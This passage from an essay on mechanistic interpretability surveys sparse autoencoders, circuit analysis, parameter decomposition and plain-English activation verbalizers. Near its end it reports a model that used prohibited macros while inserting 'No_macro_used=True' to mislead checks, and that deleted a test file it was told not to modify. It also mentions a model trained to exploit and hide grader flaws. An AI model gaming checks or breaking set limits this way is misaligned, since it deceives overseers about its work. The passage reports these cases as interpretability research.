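Longer dictionaries reveal more features, but they also divide up the ones that shorter dictionaries have already found, which researchers call feature splitting. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this because it assumes that a model has a fixed set of features. The small Sonnet dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the medium one had two, and the large one had eleven. In the one-layer model, the 512-entry dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text.

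That third feature is evidence that splitting can reveal real distinctions, since nobody had thought to look for it. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would contain and smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, researchers could check a smaller dictionary first and look at the finer features only where necessary, and the exact length of the complete list would matter less. But features in one dictionary can both split and merge to form those in the next larger one, so the smaller dictionary isn't a neat summary, and checking its features doesn't necessarily cover everything in the larger one.

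The training loss can also favor entries for things the model doesn't store as separate features. When Texas and jazz are both present in the earlier example, the two neurons have the values 0.5 and 0.87. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every direction has length 1. An autoencoder that rebuilt these values from a Texas entry and a jazz entry, each at full strength, would have a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. With a spare entry pointing directly at (0.5, 0.87), it could rebuild the values just as well with a penalty of only 0.1. The dictionary would then list "Texas and jazz" as a single feature, though the model stores Texas and jazz as two separate features.

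With more concepts, such combinations could make up most of the list. If a model represents a hundred colours and a hundred shapes separately, 200 features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a large enough dictionary could have an entry for each of the 10,000 combinations. Gao and colleagues described an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry at a time could rebuild every set of activations perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it about their structure. A longer list therefore isn't always more complete, and some of the billion entries in the estimate above might be combinations like these.

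Other structures may not fit into a list of directions. For instance, a model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A dictionary would have to represent that circle as separate directions, and the number of entries would depend on how finely the circle was divided. Templeton and colleagues considered features with more than one dimension quite plausible. They also expected many features to be spread over several layers, in which case an autoencoder trained on one layer would find only part of each.

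Enumerative safety depends on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, which is the claim that everything a model computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand by itself. If that were true, a long enough list of these directions would describe the whole computation. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that models represent many concepts as directions. But researchers could find millions of such concepts without showing that the model computes with nothing else.

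One reason to doubt the strong version is that concepts have no obvious smallest unit. "Dog" might be one feature or a combination of features for every breed, and neither answer is clearly right. Another reason is that some directions may have no meaning outside the computation they serve. For example, a model might have something like the counter programmers use to track how many times a step has been repeated. Nobody could label a counter by looking at the text that activates it, because it doesn't stand for anything in the text.

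The most serious doubt is that a model may know something without having a feature for it. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any single part that represents the rule for knights, because the rule may result from many circuits acting together. Sonnet might likewise be able to name some London boroughs without having a feature for each, so a larger dictionary might not include all of the missing 40 per cent. Greenblatt's worry that understandable parts could combine into scheming is an example of the same problem.

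Part of the activations also seems impossible to capture with a dictionary of any size. The autoencoders in the Sonnet experiments could have left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. OpenAI's team fitted a formula to the error of its GPT-4 autoencoders and found that it worked much better with a constant term for error that remains however many entries the dictionary has. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 23 per cent for 16 million entries and 20 per cent for a billion, and the share never falls below 18 per cent. The team suggested that the remainder might be noise or some other kind of structure. A billion entries is far outside the range they tested, so the numbers are only a guide. If they are roughly right, adding entries alone will not produce a complete account, and explaining the rest would require another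 kind of autoencoder or a different method.

Current autoencoders can also miss features that are known to exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four recent designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation, slightly more than the minimum reported for Sonnet. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so we can't assume the same recovery rate for Sonnet. But the result means that good reconstruction, which is what most of the scaling results measure, is very weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

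### Google DeepMind's test of whether the entries are useful

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if dictionaries were finding a model's real concepts, they should make some practical task easier. They tested this on detecting when a user asks for something harmful, and published the results in March 2025.

Smith and his colleagues compared dictionary features with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. To make a probe, researchers label examples as having or lacking some property, then train a single direction in the model's activations to separate the two groups. They don't need to know what else the model represents. Smith and his colleagues expected a probe to do well on prompts like the ones it was trained on. They thought dictionary features might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts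 should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

The team used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

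Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on one dictionary feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

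The features did help Smith and colleagues with one thing, which was quickly spotting irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the original data. A probe could have used these differences, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, as a shortcut. The team cleaned up the data before the comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed. The team thought they could probably have found the problem without the autoencoder, given more time.

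After this and several similar failures elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected autoencoders to help in investigating puzzling behaviour, but they no longer believed that a little extra work would make models easy to understand, and they weren't sure that "true concepts" exist in a model. They were more hopeful about research into specific faults, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "Texas" feature might be inactive on "Dallas" because Dallas has its own feature. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to have reduced absorption considerably.

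Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the main comparison didn't test whether dictionaries are complete. Even a perfect dictionary, he argued, might not give better detectors if each detector could use only a few features. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the comparison was only one reason for the change of direction, along with the other failed applications and the known faults of autoencoders. The team member added that if dictionaries were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

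Marks is right about the detectors restricted to a few features, but his objection doesn't explain why the probe on the rebuilt activations did worse, since that probe could use everything the dictionary kept. Some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent must therefore have been lost when the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, or have become harder to extract. This is probably the most worrying result in the study for anyone who wants to find every dangerous feature.

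Another reply questioned the choice of task. The benchmark uses a human definition of harmful intent, but the model's own concept may be slightly different. A linear probe trained on the human definition would find the closest match to it, while a dictionary might correctly find the model's concept and score worse as a result. The commenter suggested testing whether dictionary features can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test for reverse engineering, which aims to learn how the model works, not how well its activations match human categories.

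Other researchers obtained similar results on a wider range of tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that dictionary features sometimes beat simpler methods on particular datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. The study did not rule out other uses. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers reported that the features repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once they were compared with a strong enough method.

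Marks has never thought that interpretability needs a complete list. He suspects that an exhaustive and highly accurate account would be worth little more than a vague one, so he is content to use autoencoders to sort activations into rough groups. But during the exchange he realised that many people had been excited about autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety. He wrote that those people probably do have "a big update to make".

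## How much work does it take to explain one circuit completely?

A complete account of a model also has to explain its circuits, and the work needed to explain one varies enormously. Some take about a day, while others have never been fully explained, even in a network with only 432 parameters. The effort depends less on size than one might expect, and more on whether the computation has a tidy structure and how strict a standard the explanation has to meet.

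### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

One of the most complete explanations of any transformer is of one that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. Given 100 and 50, it should answer 37, the remainder after dividing 150 by 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters.

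The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and it suggested that the network had acquired a general method. Nanda and his colleagues found that the method treats numbers as angles:

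1. **Turn each number into an angle.** If 113 steps make a full circle, each step is 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. **Add the angles.** The total is 477.9 degrees, which points in the same direction as 117.9 degrees. Going round the circle takes care of the remainder.
3. **Compare the total with every possible answer.** The angle for 37 is 117.9 degrees, so 37 matches exactly.

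The network performs the second step with identities from school trigonometry, where w is the size of one step:

**cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)**

**sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)**

In the third step, each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. But with steps of 3.19 degrees, the wrong answers 36 and 38 would both score 0.998. The network avoids relying on such near-ties by doing the calculation at five frequencies, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, each step is 14 times as large. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency. The table compares 37 with 45, weighting the five frequencies equally for simplicity.

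| Frequency | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with only the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the predictions improved slightly. Removing the five frequencies left the network guessing at random, while removing all the others did not make it less accurate.

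But the network does only one thing, and what it does matches a formula that mathematicians already knew. The researchers wouldn't have either advantage with a language model. The explanation doesn't carry over reliably even to other networks that add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes another method, nicknamed "pizza" (the one above is the "clock"), and notes that one network can run several methods in parallel.

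Networks that multiply on the same kind of clock remained poorly understood for years longer. Researchers had examined these networks with the mathematical tool that worked for addition and found a confusing mixture of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to the tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. With a tool suited to exponents, the frequencies became as tidy as they were for addition. More time with the old tool would have achieved little, which makes it hard to estimate in advance how long a circuit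 will take to explain.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. A simple rule would give the right answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

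To find out whether the model does something like this, the team worked backwards from its output, using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then copied one attention head's activations from the second run into the first, but only along chosen connections. If the model's preference for Mary fell, those connections mattered.

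The researchers first found "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. They then found heads that stop the name movers from attending to John, and earlier heads that detect that John has appeared twice. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including eight backups and two heads that make the right answer less likely.

When the team fixed all the heads outside the 26-head circuit at their average output, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for Mary, measured as the difference between the two names' scores. But the MLPs were still running normally, and the circuit does not explain them. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads achieved the 87 per cent with help from parts that nobody has explained.

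Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while an extra mention of John did not raise it. They admitted that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand why it occurs. Their first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, found a similar small set of heads affecting the output, but some of them behaved differently, so explaining that model would mean doing much of the work again.

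### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers have studied a far more capable model by accepting a less exact account. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method and tests it on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million features and, unlike an autoencoder, is trained to imitate what the MLPs compute. For each prompt, software graphs which features influenced which others and removes the weaker connections. The researchers then group related features by hand and test the result by suppressing those groups in the real model.

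In one case, researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model began the second. Changing these features at that point changed the last word of the second line, but changing them elsewhere did not. This is good evidence that the model plans its rhymes at least sometimes, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

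Lindsey and his colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples capture "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

Their method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so a graph cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Wang and colleagues left nearly the opposite gap, since they explained much of the attention and none of the MLPs. The transcoder's output also differs from the real activations, and each graph represents this difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

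Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. When the team suppresses a group of features, it holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer will match the graph even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

### Training models to have simpler circuits

OpenAI's approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which removes the connections those weights represent. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few inputs and outputs, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

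The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. They fixed the rest of the network at its average activations across the training text. For the same accuracy on these tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares circuits like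 this with the Mary and John circuit, whose 26 heads contain 64 channels each, 1,664 in total. His team explained behaviours he considers about as complex with half a dozen channels and neurons.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than the trick with Mary's name, because it depends on the details of the mechanism.

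Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. They did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret, so a day per circuit is probably close to the minimum.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves its predictions and makes its circuits easier to read, but Gao and his colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. If that ratio held at the frontier, training a sparse equivalent of a $100 million model would cost between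 $10 billion and $100 billion. The team considers it infeasible to interpret frontier models fully by this method or to build sparse models to replace them.

The method requires training a new model because the zeros have to be present while the network learns. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, so the network can improve only by making better use of a few connections. A finished dense model has already spread its computation over many connections.

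As a partial solution, the team trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These are early results on two small tasks, but they suggest a sparse model could help explain a narrow part of an existing model, such as how it refuses requests.

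Follow-up work tested individual weights, which is close to what the Deep Blue standard requires. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, but the same wasn't true of the dense models it tested.

### Taking the weights of an existing model apart

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models. It rewrites each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

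**W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …**

Each piece detects one direction, v, in the incoming activations and writes one direction, u, to the output. A piece might detect an open bracket and write a signal that makes a closing bracket more likely. There are endless ways to split a matrix into such pieces, so the training favours pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces should also leave the model's output unchanged.

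The last requirement is that researchers can remove unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the model's output. This is harder to meet than it sounds because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose piece A raises the score of an answer by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so researchers who tested only that combination would wrongly conclude that neither piece matters. Removing only A lowers the score by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach practical for small networks by testing random combinations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the most damaging combinations and took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

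They ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model uses an average of 205 per token. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations back into scores, which hold more than half of the parameters. When the team allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects autoencoders. This suggests that a model may have a definite list of parts.

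Attention heads also often seem to be the wrong unit to study. None of the pieces the team examined in one attention layer sat entirely within a single head. For example, one pair of pieces acts through several heads to make the model attend to the previous word.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. With unneeded pieces removed, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on how the team removed them. This result is respectable, since OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10 per cent on the same measure while replacing only one layer, though comparisons between such different models are rough. When the team ran the search for damaging combinations for 160 steps instead of 20, the decomposition failed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an accurate decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but they don't claim that theirs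 is accurate enough.

A loose test can miss much of a circuit, as one small case shows. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 54.7 per cent to a closing ">". With a simple test, the team found a circuit of only 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly. That circuit failed completely under a stricter test, which allowed damaging combinations of the other pieces. For a nearly identical prediction, one word earlier, the stricter test produced a circuit of 162 pieces.

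The simple test was also wrong about which parts matter. It suggested that the model didn't need certain pieces in an attention layer, but removing them from the real model cut the probability of the bracket to 1.5 per cent. Even after studying the larger circuit piece by piece, the researchers couldn't work out what one piece in that layer responds to.

They also tried to edit the model by changing the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

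### A network with 432 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to researchers who hope to explain networks completely. In the family ARC has studied most, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second-largest.

ARC's definition of full understanding is unusually strict. An explanation has to show, from the weights alone, why the network is as accurate as it is. ARC then counts, in bits, the coincidences the explanation takes for granted. Finding that a weight is positive adds one bit, the same as correctly guessing a coin toss. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce it.

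The smallest example has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of its weights takes 14 bits, four comparisons between pairs of quantities take 4 more, and two near-equalities take 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly low enough. The explanation also predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers.

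The network with 432 parameters handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC explained 5 of its 16 neurons. Several of these track the largest number so far while leaving one out, which helps to find the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, for example, the largest number is 9 unless the 9 is left out, and then it is 7. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But the handmade network doesn't fully explain how the trained one works, because it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have too many connections to match with anything in it.

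ARC has also set an easier goal of estimating the network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as one could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. ARC would consider even this a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection.

The network that adds on a clock has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's network, yet researchers understand it much better. Its weights follow a regular mathematical pattern, while ARC's network seems to be a compact collection of approximations. Large language models may contain both kinds of computation. ARC's standard is stricter than most safety questions require. Still, language models can easily do the tasks these tiny networks do, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover those tasks.

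### Why circuits don't simply add up

Nobody knows how many circuits a frontier model has. If it had a million, and each took a researcher one day to explain, the work would take 4,000 researcher-years at 250 working days a year. That estimate holds only if researchers can explain each circuit separately and then combine the explanations.

Self-repair is one reason to doubt this. Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 Small to fail when they removed all its name movers, but its preference for Mary fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They guessed that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. An explanation of the name movers is incomplete unless it also covers the heads that replace them.

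Wang and colleagues then tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. They could test only some of the roughly 67 million possible selections from 26 heads. Random selections revealed no serious gap, but a deliberate search found selections for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87 per cent of the original preference for Mary. The model therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

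Parts that suppress others cause a different problem, because a circuit that omits them can appear to match the model better than a more complete one. Two heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes. A simpler circuit without these heads or the spare heads kept about 97 per cent of the model's preference for Mary, compared with 87 per cent for the full circuit.

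Circuits also share parts. GPT-2 Small's induction heads normally continue a repeated pattern, but in the circuit for Mary and John they help signal where John's name first appeared. In OpenAI's sparse model, the main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses 9 of them. The corresponding parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, the two pieces that attend to the previous word are active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. An explanation of such a part based on one task could be accurate and still cover little of what the part does.

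Sharing could also save work, since researchers wouldn't have to explain a common part from scratch each time. Gao and colleagues hope that the same patterns recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes. The bracket-counting mistake that appeared in both kinds of model supports this a little, but GPT-2 Medium and the different ways of adding on a clock are evidence against relying on that hope.

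The table compares the main cases. The shares explained measure different things, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

| Study | Parameters | Behaviour | Share explained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | About 227,000 | Addition on a 113-hour clock | 95% of the variation in output scores | May not apply to other networks that add |
| Wang and colleagues | About 124 million | Choosing between two names | 87% of the difference in scores | MLPs, and routes outside the circuit |
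| Lindsey and colleagues | Not public | Many, one prompt at a time | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Attention patterns and error nodes |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions non-zero | Simple choices in Python code | Nearly all of the performance on the simplest task, for about a day's work | Applies mainly to newly trained models |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million | General text prediction | Equivalent to 8–27% of the original training | Fails under strong tests |
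| ARC | 432 | Finding the second-largest of ten numbers | 5 of 16 neurons | The other 11 neurons |

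## How fast has the field moved since 2020?

In 2020 Chris Olah and a few colleagues began publishing *Circuits*, a series of articles in the online journal Distill about how the image-recognition network InceptionV1 works. That network has about 7 million parameters. By 2026 researchers at Anthropic were examining the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most advanced model at the time, before its release. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but if this one has a trillion parameters, the networks under study have become more than 100,000 times as large in six years.

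Progress looks much slower when measured by the share of a model's computation that researchers have explained, or by the strictness of the tests their explanations have passed. The table lists some of the main steps.

| Year | Network studied | Parameters | How researchers tested the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | InceptionV1 | About 7 million | Writing the weights of a curve detector by hand |
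| 2022 | GPT-2 Small | About 124 million | Fixing the heads outside the circuit at their average output |
| 2023 | Network that adds on a clock | About 227,000 | Replacing its output scores with a formula |
| 2024 | GPT-4, one layer | Not public | Running the model on rebuilt activations |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Suppressing groups of features, one prompt at a time |
| 2026 | Four-layer language model | 67 million | Removing unneeded pieces in damaging combinations |
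| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, one layer | Not public | Rebuilding activations from a description in English |

Researchers still use strict tests on small networks and much looser checks on frontier models. For example, Olah's colleagues understood curve detection in InceptionV1 well enough to build a working detector by hand.

The share explained is harder to track because studies rarely measure the same thing. The best available comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary and the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues from two years later. The decomposition scored about as well or better while covering all four layers of its model instead of one. That is real progress, since errors build up when researchers replace every layer, but the model was far smaller than GPT-4.

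### How expectations rose and fell

Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries for a one-layer transformer in October 2023. Olah, a co-author, said at the time that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem, meaning that the method worked in principle and the remaining difficulty was making it work on large models.

Some people outside the field claimed far more progress. According to If Anyone Builds It, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a 2023 briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. Neel Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted it wasn't true.

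Olah's prediction was partly right. In 2024 engineers made dictionaries work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but the larger dictionaries revealed problems that better engineering might not solve, such as features that keep splitting and a remainder that no dictionary seems to capture. Practical tests in 2025 then gave disappointing results.

By July 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, as he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He had once thought interpretability had a small chance of achieving something enormous, and now thought it had a good chance of achieving something moderately important. One reason was that he didn't expect researchers to overcome the obstacles before competition pushed companies into deploying AI systems at or above human level. A pause would weaken that argument, but it wouldn't affect his other one, that we shouldn't expect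 any kind of safety research to make us nearly certain that a model isn't deceptive.

Nanda also told Wiblin about an early success that later work called into question. One team had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave train directions to Rome when someone asked how to reach the tower, so the team seemed to have found a stored fact and changed it. Nanda compares the model's memory to a database, in which the edit could have replaced the old record or added several new ones that drowned it out. Later researchers found evidence that the edit had drowned out the old record. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The original result therefore represented less progress than it had seemed to.

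Research continued despite the disappointment. Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding five months after Nanda's interview, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes continuing work on new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

### Descriptions in plain English

A feature dictionary or a circuit graph still needs an expert to interpret it, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, so anyone can read the result. Training one is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by training a second model to turn the description back into numbers:

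1. They record the activations at one token, in one layer of the model they want to study.
2. They feed these numbers to the verbalizer, a copy of the same model, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens of description.
3. They give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer in question. It produces a new set of activations.
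4. They compare the new activations with the originals. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the trip through English:

**Share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)**

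If the error averages 0.3 and the distance averages 1, the share explained is 0.7. The team's autoencoders explained between 0.6 and 0.8. Two years earlier, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had explained at least 0.65. The new method is therefore not clearly more complete by this measure, though the models and layers differ.

Its advantage is that researchers can find things they had no reason to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then traced the problem to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

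A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about those flaws from documents describing an invented research paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with a verbalizer could find it without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. This is strong evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. But verbalizers trained on a later layer described individual quirks and never mentioned the cause.

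Anthropic also used a verbalizer in the tests it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one training task prohibited macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. At that line, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model had written nothing about being graded.

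In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. Anthropic's feature dictionary had an entry related to knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no entry for graders and suspect the dictionary was too small. They did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did, so these cases are evidence of what the model represented but not of why it acted.

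The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text on Korean history, the verbalizer's description included a chronicle that was not in the text. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens. They can check these rules only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up the model's actual reasoning.

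A more basic objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Slava Chalnev independently invented a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions from his method identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

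An experiment posted on a research forum in 2026 makes the objection more serious. The experimenters began training an autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter model with absurd descriptions. It rebuilt the activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked their own descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them and translating them into French, which did little harm to the reconstruction. That rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but false statements would also survive translation. The forum result may not hold for larger models, but it means that a high reconstruction score alone is weak evidence that a description is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets a more direct test, which is whether descriptions reveal things a model can't or won't report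 when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

Even a perfectly accurate verbalizer would describe only what a model represents at one point, without explaining how the model got there. For the Dallas prompt, its output might be "Texas" for a middle layer, but that wouldn't show which parts of the network turned Dallas into Texas. The descriptions are also long. A 32-layer model has 320 sets of layer activations for that ten-token sentence, so at 500 tokens each, the full description would be 160,000 tokens.

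### The Jacobian lens

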